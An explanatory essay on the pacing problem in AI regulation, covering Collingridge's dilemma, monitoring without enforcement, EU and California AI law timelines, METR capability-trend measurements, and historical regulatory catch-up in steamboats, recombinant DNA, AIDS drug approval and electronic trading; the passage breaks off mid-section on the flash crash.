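# Governing AI safety when regulators are slower than the technology, and what public monitoring can do without enforcement

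## What is the pacing problem, and what is monitoring without enforcement?

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. Legal scholars popularised the term around 2011, in work on biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing. It is now common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where developers release new systems every few months and a statute can take years to pass. One response is monitoring without enforcement, in which a public or independent body regularly collects information about what developers and their systems do and publishes the findings, even where nobody has the power to order a change. Enforcement means using legal power to compel, forbid or punish an act.

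### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The idea of a pacing problem is older than the term. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that tools, factories and machines usually change first, and that the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to them follow after a delay, which he called a cultural lag. He tried to measure this lag in how the United States dealt with industrial accidents. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been careless, or had been injured through a colleague's mistake. That law had suited small workshops with hand tools. Ogburn used figures on coal, iron, railways and industrial employment to estimate that the country needed automatic compensation for injured workers by sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most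 industrial states didn't have it until about 1915, so he put the lag at roughly half a century.

Ogburn could date the new laws to the year, but he had no accident statistics for the early period, so he had to judge when the need for the laws arose. Later measurements of regulatory delay tend to rely on a similar judgment about when the delay began. His comparison with Europe also suggests that the machinery alone doesn't explain the delay, since Germany passed a compensation law in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, decades before most American states.

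Larry Downes, a consultant and writer on digital business, restated the idea as the "Law of Disruption", which holds that technology changes exponentially while social, political and economic systems change incrementally. This implies a gap that keeps widening. *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption* (Selby, 2010), a review of his 2009 book, traces the phrase to a 1998 book and notes that Downes distrusts regulators and would leave most of the internet to the market.

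Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, started from a similar premise but drew the opposite lesson, that law has to keep up. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that the gap is growing because technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he said, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight altogether.

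One of his examples of an obsolete rule concerns air pollution. The US Congress tied its clean-up requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. To avoid this mistake, the drafters only had to expect science to advance, not foresee an invention. The European Union's AI Act came close to the other kind of gap. Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that the European Commission's 2021 draft covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat general-purpose systems at the end of 2023.

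However, a delay is not always a failure. Margan points out in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that rules normally follow inventions, and that regulators often wait on purpose to learn what a product does or whether it will survive. He uses "pacing problem" only for unreasonable lags. By that definition, the number of years between a technology and its law is weak evidence of a pacing problem until someone shows what harm the delay caused. The same applies to any estimate of how far AI regulation is behind.

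### Collingridge's dilemma

Deliberate waiting has a price of its own, and the British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were plain and change had become very hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, set out the reasoning as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

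1. Anyone who tries to control a technology either acts early, on predictions of its effects, or waits and reacts to the effects as they appear.
2. Acting early fails, because nobody can predict the effects reliably.
3. Reacting later fails, because by then the technology has become too rigid to change.
4. Therefore attempts to control technology fail.

A technology becomes hard to change as other things come to depend on it. Once roads, suburbs and fuel supplies have been built around the car, changing the car means changing them too. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, treats the Collingridge dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but they are not the same. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but early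 in the life of a technology it would still not know what the law should contain.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Many researchers have tried to improve prediction, for instance with Bayesian decision theory, which assigns probabilities to uncertain outcomes. Collingridge thought this hopeless, because in the early years nobody can list the possible outcomes. He tried to reduce rigidity instead, and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly.

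*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes Collingridge's practical advice. Planners should keep several technical options open and choose low fixed costs when they cannot tell how much a correction would cost. Many small units are safer than a few huge ones. Long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are warning signs. Collingridge also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology was established, for as long as debate about it remained possible, and he warned that experts cling to favoured technologies when the people checking them are too lenient or lack independence.

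Monitoring is therefore part of the remedy from the start, since people can't quickly correct a mistake they aren't looking for. Croy's main objection concerns the cost of correctability, which includes the cost of monitoring. In 1908 nobody could monitor air pollution from cars or estimate what monitoring it would cost, so the advice to take the most correctable path gives the least guidance in the early years, when Collingridge most wanted people to follow it. Croy argued that most technologies are partly predictable, so the choice is not between early ignorance and late knowledge. He thought developers should ensure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options they pursue are correctable.

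Experience since 1980 partly supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, observes that even new technologies often cause harm through familiar physical processes, such as emissions, whose effects regulators can work out from existing chemistry. But it counts diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases. General-purpose AI looks more like a hard case, although some of its dangers, such as computer network break-ins, work through mechanisms that security engineers already know well.

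### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

In AI policy, the same bind is called the evidence dilemma. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state it as their concern in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review requested by the governments that met at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, with contributions from more than 100 experts. As summarised in Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, governments may expose citizens to harm if they act too slowly, but may design their measures badly if they act without solid technical understanding.

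Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies. Collingridge's 1980 account concerned technology that becomes hard to change, but law can become hard to change too, and a bad early rule may outlast the facts that inspired it. Ziosi and colleagues propose producing evidence faster. They see this as the purpose of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI systems, under which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check their claims.

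A few companies hold much of the evidence. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They commonly test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Testers might check whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network, or whether it gives the practical help a beginner would need to make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a test finds one. In it, the company typically promises to add certain protections before release if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

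These tests do not always give a clear answer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI, major developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies themselves had to decide how to respond to that uncertainty. Most frameworks are still voluntary. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, test results from before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use, and developers often keep control of the key information.

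### To observe, to publish, to recommend, to compel

Suppose a developer's tests cannot rule out that its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer has promised in its safety framework to use strong safeguards in that case, but it plans to release the model with safeguards that some of its own engineers consider weak. An outside body takes an interest in the release.

The power to observe would let that body read the test results, examine the safeguards and perhaps run its own tests. Without it, the body depends on disclosure, meaning whatever the company publishes about itself. The power to publish would let the body tell customers, investors, journalists and legislators that the safeguards fall short of the promise, and any of them might then act. The power to recommend would let it propose a specific remedy, such as holding the model back until the safeguards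 pass a stated test. The company could refuse, but anyone could then check whether it followed the recommendation. Only the power to compel is enforcement, because it would let the body stop the release or fine the company for going ahead.

A person or institution can have one of these powers without the others. A university researcher can publish and make recommendations using only public information. A government laboratory may have full access to a company but be unable to disclose what it learns, because it signed a confidentiality agreement to get that access. A court can compel, but it does not monitor anyone and acts only when a case is brought.

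### Three arrangements under one name

Writers use "monitoring without enforcement" for arrangements that put quite different pressures on a company.

In the weakest arrangement, the monitor has no legal power. A research institute or voluntary association sees only what the developer agrees to show it and what it can find out from outside, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access the next time. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) examine professional associations that promote ethical AI. The worst such an association can do to a member is damage its reputation or expel it, and they conclude that this rarely deters misconduct where the commercial stakes are high. Their conclusion is about associations that police their own members, so it leaves open how much an outsider with no such ties could achieve.

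Other watchers can demand information by law but cannot act on what they learn. In the example, the developer would have to hand over its test results and might be fined for withholding or falsifying them, but the watcher could not delay the release. Such fines enforce only the duty to disclose. Although the watcher no longer depends on the company's goodwill, it still needs staff who can assess what it receives, and Currie and colleagues note that many regulators lack the expertise to audit AI systems whose inner workings are opaque.

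Some authorities could order a change or impose a fine but do not. They may lack staff or political support, or companies may give way first. A legal power held in reserve like this is a backstop. According to BISI, the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act begin on 2 August 2026. Once it has them, even if the Commission only asks questions, developers will have a reason to answer that they would not have with a research institute, because the Commission could use those powers.

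These arrangements can all look alike from outside: someone publishes a critical report, no penalty follows, and the company changes its practice. Where a backstop exists, the company may have acted because it feared an order rather than because of the publicity, and the same report from a watcher without legal power could have no effect. Applying evidence that monitoring works in one arrangement to another therefore requires an argument about why the company responded.

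### Two meanings of "public"

"Public monitoring" is also ambiguous. It can mean monitoring by government bodies or monitoring whose results are published. A state laboratory that tests models in confidence and reports to ministers fits only the first meaning, while a charity that posts its test results online fits only the second.

Whether findings are confidential or public affects who can act on them. Confidential findings can influence a company directly, or through the officials who receive them, but they give customers, investors and voters nothing to act on. Public findings reach those people and also let other researchers check for errors. But publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes them, and a company that expects its test results to be published may share less with monitors.

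## How far behind AI is regulation, and is slowness the real trouble?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its strictest duties will not apply until 2028. California took about two years to go from its first bill on frontier models to a law in force, and US federal agencies often take around four years to write a significant rule. AI models improved greatly over each of these periods, although measures differ on how much and when. Several legal scholars nevertheless think speed is the wrong thing to worry about.

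### The dates on the regulatory side

The slowest part of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps police assess whether a person will reoffend. Emborg explains in Verfassungsblog that all three drafts of the Act required providers of such systems to manage risks, meet data-quality standards and assess their own compliance before sale. Most of these duties were originally due in August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the Act. Paech reports in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that EU lawmakers had agreed by May 2026 to postpone the toughest high-risk obligations.

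| Step in the AI Act | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Bans on certain practices apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 64 |
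| Last of the postponed high-risk duties apply | 2028 | more than 80 |

Parliament and Council took 32 months to agree on the Act and about six months to agree to delay part of it. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were not ready.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill in August, less than seven months after its introduction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.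 He asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The new law requires disclosure and incident reports, but not audits or the ability to shut a model down.

The best official figures on US agencies come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules through four agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Sixteen hand-picked rules can't represent all rulemaking, but the GAO found longer delays in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. These figures count from when an agency starts work on a rule,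 so they leave out the time it took to decide that the rule was necessary.

### How fast AI is changing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks in human time. The model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

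OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of more than five hours, roughly 90 times as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

METR's newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported results on 20 November 2026 for a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked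 several models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough.

The longest time horizons are the least certain, because METR has few very long tasks and has mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long people need for them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits one of her forecasts and cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor had reached about five hours ten weeks earlier. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

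A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google, which was about nine minutes. If he is right, AI is further from replacing a research team than the chart suggests. This is less reassuring about computer break-ins, because a program can often check whether an attempt worked, as it can in METR's tasks.

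The pace of AI looks different when measured by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed them two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

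Researchers disagree about what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then made two years of ordinary progress at once. If so, the new rate may not last. Loss is also a very incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training. A regulator who had watched only loss would have seen almost no progress while the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from three and a half minutes to three and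 a half hours.

### What a delay means when the technology keeps doubling

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a delay of *L* months. With a delay of four years, the GAO's average, and a doubling time of six months, there are 48/6 = 8 doublings, which multiply the quantity by 2⁸ = 256. A rule written for models that complete one-hour tasks would then take effect when models complete 256-hour tasks, each equal to more than six weeks of full-time work.

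| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Growth over 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 13 | 175 |
| 6 months | 16 | 256 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 48 | 2,300 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 300 | 87,000 |

The results vary so much because the doubling time is in the exponent. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which over four years means growth of about 13,000-fold at the low end and about 540-fold at the high end. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore too uncertain to use as forecasts. The table does show how much a shorter delay helps, since halving the delay reduces the growth to its square root.

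A 256-fold increase in the time horizon does not imply a 256-fold increase in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Harm also depends on who can use a model, how good its safeguards are and how well potential victims protect themselves. An ability might grow a hundredfold without making any new harm possible, and then a small further gain might let a model break into networks that had kept it out. The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that a rule referring to a fixed level of ability, or to a test that today's models fail, will probably be out of date when it takes effect.

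### Where the time goes

A regulatory delay is the sum of several delays with different causes. Officials have to notice a development, diagnose what is wrong, decide on a response, put it into practice and enforce it.

People are slow to notice problems when products spread faster than anyone can examine them. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, as Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog. Specialists at METR also fall behind, because they need at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and don't have the staff to cover every release. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons (the length of tasks a model can complete, in human working time) above 16 hours.

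Regulators can fail to identify a problem even when the facts are public. OpenAI presented GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, almost a year before the Commission proposed an AI Act that did not define general-purpose AI. More often, the facts are private. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. But having access to the evidence didn't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

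Decisions take a long time when people disagree about what they want. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in less than seven months, but the governor's objections then added a year. In the EU, the Council did not settle its position on the AI Act until December 2022, and Parliament until June 2023. Negotiations between the institutions then took about six more months.

Regulators need standards, guidance and staff to implement a law. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, less than a month before the duties it covers took effect. In the United States, experts the GAO consulted blamed OSHA's slow rulemaking on a growing number of procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the high standard of proof that courts demand.

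Enforcement can take longer than any earlier stage of regulation, because a company with good lawyers can contest each step. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google in November 2010 and fined the company in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, almost 14 years after the case began.

Monitoring helps mainly with the first two delays. Better information about frontier models might have led the Commission to write a different draft in 2021, but it would have done little to speed up the Google case, where the parties spent years arguing about law as well as facts.

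### The case against blaming speed

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that complaints about law lagging behind technology conflate several problems. A new technology may create a need for a special rule. It may also leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make the old rule apply to the wrong cases, or remove the rule's purpose. Courts can settle some of these problems without new legislation. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard similarly argued in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that the main challenge is to resolve familiar kinds of legal uncertainty in new settings: whether existing law applies, whether it still produces good results, and which institution should decide.

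Much existing law already applies to AI. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay him, without relying on any AI statute. Laws against hacking cover a person who uses a model to break into a network, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about any product. Counting the years until a country passes an AI law therefore overstates how long AI goes ungoverned.

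However, general law works best for harms like the traveller's, because he knew that he had lost money and who had misled him. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, and would find it hard to prove that better safeguards by the developer would have prevented the attack. A lawsuit also comes after the harm. That is too late for a very large disaster, and the damages could exceed what the company can pay.

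In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones questioned the idea that law and technology are in a race. She argued that law helps shape what people build and how they use it, so it is misleading to say that law cannot keep up, as if technology arrived from outside. Copyright and liability rules, for instance, already affect which data AI companies train on and which products they are willing to sell. Jones's argument makes the gap look less inevitable, though the gap still exists. It fits with Emborg's observation that governments could also narrow the gap by slowing the development or release of AI, an option that opponents often dismiss as impossible.

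Slowness can also be worthwhile, because public comment and judicial review give the people a rule affects a chance to find its mistakes. Emborg notes that wider powers for the Commission to amend the AI Act on its own would speed up regulation but somewhat weaken its democratic legitimacy, although Parliament and Council could still object to each change. But careful procedure does not always change the outcome. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA gathered the evidence and issued the same limit again in 1987, so workers waited nine years for a rule that was better supported but no stricter.

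Some delays result from political decisions rather than slow institutions. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. Better procedures would not have prevented either decision. EU lawmakers agreed on the postponement in six months, which suggests that EU institutions can move fast when lawmakers want them to. The year after the veto gave California time to take expert advice, and the resulting law requires less of developers. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether SB 1047 required too much. Paech argues that such delay is never neutral, because business practices become entrenched while governments wait. The postponed EU rules exempt systems that companies deploy before the new deadlines, so a later deadline exempts more systems.

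The best answer to the critics is probably that regulators lack information and staff more than speed, and his comparison with finance also supports this. Before the 2008 crisis, firms outside the banking rules performed bank-like functions worth about $60 trillion, and regulators could see almost none of it. Later reforms forced more disclosure, and Paech thinks they worked where governments paid for new data systems and skilled supervisors. The same holds for AI, where an agency that understood the companies' test results could often act under powers it already has.

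Speed still matters for this remedy, because information about AI goes out of date. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models released a year after an inspection can complete tasks about ten times as long as those the inspected models could.

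## How did earlier regulators catch up with fast-moving industries?

Regulators have fallen behind new technologies before, and in several industries they later closed much of the gap. In the United States, this was true of steamboats, genetic engineering, AIDS drugs, electronic share trading and, after a financial crisis, derivatives. The delays varied widely. Regulators approved new trading halts five weeks after a stock market crash in 2010. Congress took 28 years from its first failed bill to pass a steamboat law that made a measurable difference.

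### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats spread along the Mississippi and its tributaries before their crews understood steam. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated that travel on these rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 594 million in 1838, counting passengers and crew. Some engineers had apprenticed for only three months. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fires kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

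Congress responded to steamboat explosions one disaster at a time. The Aetna blew up in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, but a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed in the House. After the Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, such as the belief that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation within months.

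The Act of 1838 was weak. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria. The U.S. Congress told them to inspect "when called upon", and their only income was the five dollars the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

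Explosions continued, and the encyclopaedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress acted again. The rates from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so either most of the 700 died elsewhere or one of the figures is wrong.

The Act of 1852 created a federal steamboat inspection service at public expense. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* describes nine supervising inspectors appointed by the President, with local inspectors under them. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order changes to a boat at any time. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until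 it complied.

Langlois and colleagues tested the effects of both laws statistically, controlling for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They detected no effect from the 1838 Act. Their estimates imply about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile and about 83% fewer deaths after the 1852 Act. This effect disappeared when they repeated the test with the law dated to 1848 or 1850. Their figures imply that explosions killed about 1,190 people on the western rivers in the eight years to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, although travel was over 70% higher then.

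However, steamboat explosions per person-mile had already fallen by almost three quarters between 1825 and 1837, before any federal law. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted an independent pump that kept water flowing at the dock, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. The three economists suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. But the explosion rate fell by 72% in a single year after the Act, which is hard to explain by the slow spread of knowledge. The economists project that if the earlier trend had continued, the rivers would still have been less safe in 1860 than they actually were in 1853. The Act therefore seems to have brought forward an existing improvement by at least seven years.

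Inspection did not solve every safety problem. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of one safety device that the Treasury introduced under the Act. In 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than six times its safe passenger load. *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025) gives estimates of 1,500 to over 1,800 dead.

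### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists showed that they could splice a gene from another organism into bacteria, which then copied it. The technique, recombinant DNA, quickly moved towards commercial use. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and Genentech's founders set up the company in 1976 to exploit it.

Official rules for genetic engineering came about three years after the technique was developed. Scientists raised the alarm themselves, without an accident to prompt them. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. According to a chronology by the National Academies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee that October. Early in 1975 a conference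 at Asilomar, California, proposed that research go ahead with safeguards matched to the risks of each experiment. In June 1976 the NIH turned this idea into guidelines that ranked experiments by risk and required more secure laboratories for the riskier ones. For some experiments, the guidelines also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing a researcher's funding. Martin Cline, a doctor in California, lost some of his federal grants after he tried gene transfer on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and in July 1976 two senators urged President Ford to make sure every sector followed them.

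The NIH's early rules were strict, but some people wanted stricter ones. On the day the NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The NIH relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the dangers did not appear. The first official revision took 30 months, partly because the guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them. Even so, the guidelines probably set research back by two or three years at most.

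There were no outbreaks to count, so there are no figures like those for steamboats. The good record could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never large. Either way, the guidelines were a sensible bet for a regulator that had to decide in 1976. The burden they imposed was small compared with the harm people feared, and the NIH could loosen them later, which made them correctable in Collingridge's sense.

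### Drug approval during the AIDS epidemic

In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too slow to keep up with AIDS. Doctors first reported the disease in 1981, and by the end of 1992 it had killed more than 150,000 Americans. No company could sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, so when the agency was slow, patients went without treatment. Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA* (Olson, 2002).

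Patients pressured the FDA into making drugs available sooner. In 1987 the agency formalised "expanded access", which lets people with serious illnesses take experimental drugs before approval. In 1988 hundreds of members of the protest group ACT UP surrounded the agency's headquarters, as Giddy's *How a Drug Is Approved in the US* recounts. Pharmaceutical companies also wanted faster decisions.

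Two larger changes followed in 1992. Under accelerated approval, the FDA could approve a drug for a serious illness because it improved a substitute measure, such as a count of immune cells, that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run further trials to confirm the benefit. Congress also passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications. According to Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, officials had considered such fees since the 1950s. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that companies accepted the fees on condition that they were reasonable, that all the money went towards improving reviews, and that the FDA committed to specific targets.

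The money paid for more medical and scientific reviewers, support staff and field investigators. Jane Henney, a former head of the FDA, stresses in The Scientist's *Accelerating new drug development* that payment never guaranteed approval. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* explains that the targets set a deadline for the agency to review and act on an application, which it could meet by rejecting the application.

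Approval times fell to less than 20 months in the programme's second year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. That was about a third below Olson's earlier average. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop the fees caused, but an agency that hires more reviewers should be able to review faster. Congress has since renewed the programme six times.

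Critics think the FDA became too close to drug companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS, Industry, Congress Put FDA on a Fast Track* reports that they blame this closeness for the controversy over Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. One drug is weak evidence about a whole system, since slower reviewers might also have approved it. Accelerated approval had a clearer weakness, because some companies were slow to finish the confirming trials once their drugs were on sale. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to insist on them.

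### Electronic trading

Computers took over the trading of many American shares within about four years. The *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (January 2010), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the change. The New York Stock Exchange's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Daily trades in the shares listed there rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the exchange's portion of the volume fell from 79% to 25% because trading spread to many competing venues. The SEC had helped cause these changes with a 2005 rule that removed a protection for slower, manual markets.

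In the same document, the SEC asked whether its rules had kept pace with technology, and invited comments until 21 April 2010. The flash crash came 15 days after that deadline, on 6 May. Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to MarketWatch's summary of the official findings. Some shares traded at prices unrelated to their value. The fall did not trigger any of the existing market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a large fall.

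The regulators' first remedy was a set of circuit breakers for individual shares, which the SEC (2010) approved on 10 June. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The exchanges and their self-regulatory body, FINRA, had proposed the rule. It began as a six-month trial covering the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, so that the exchanges could adjust it. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a moving price band, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reported. But on 24 August 2015 the new system halted trading almost 1,300 times, and some traders complained that the halts made it harder to price investment funds.

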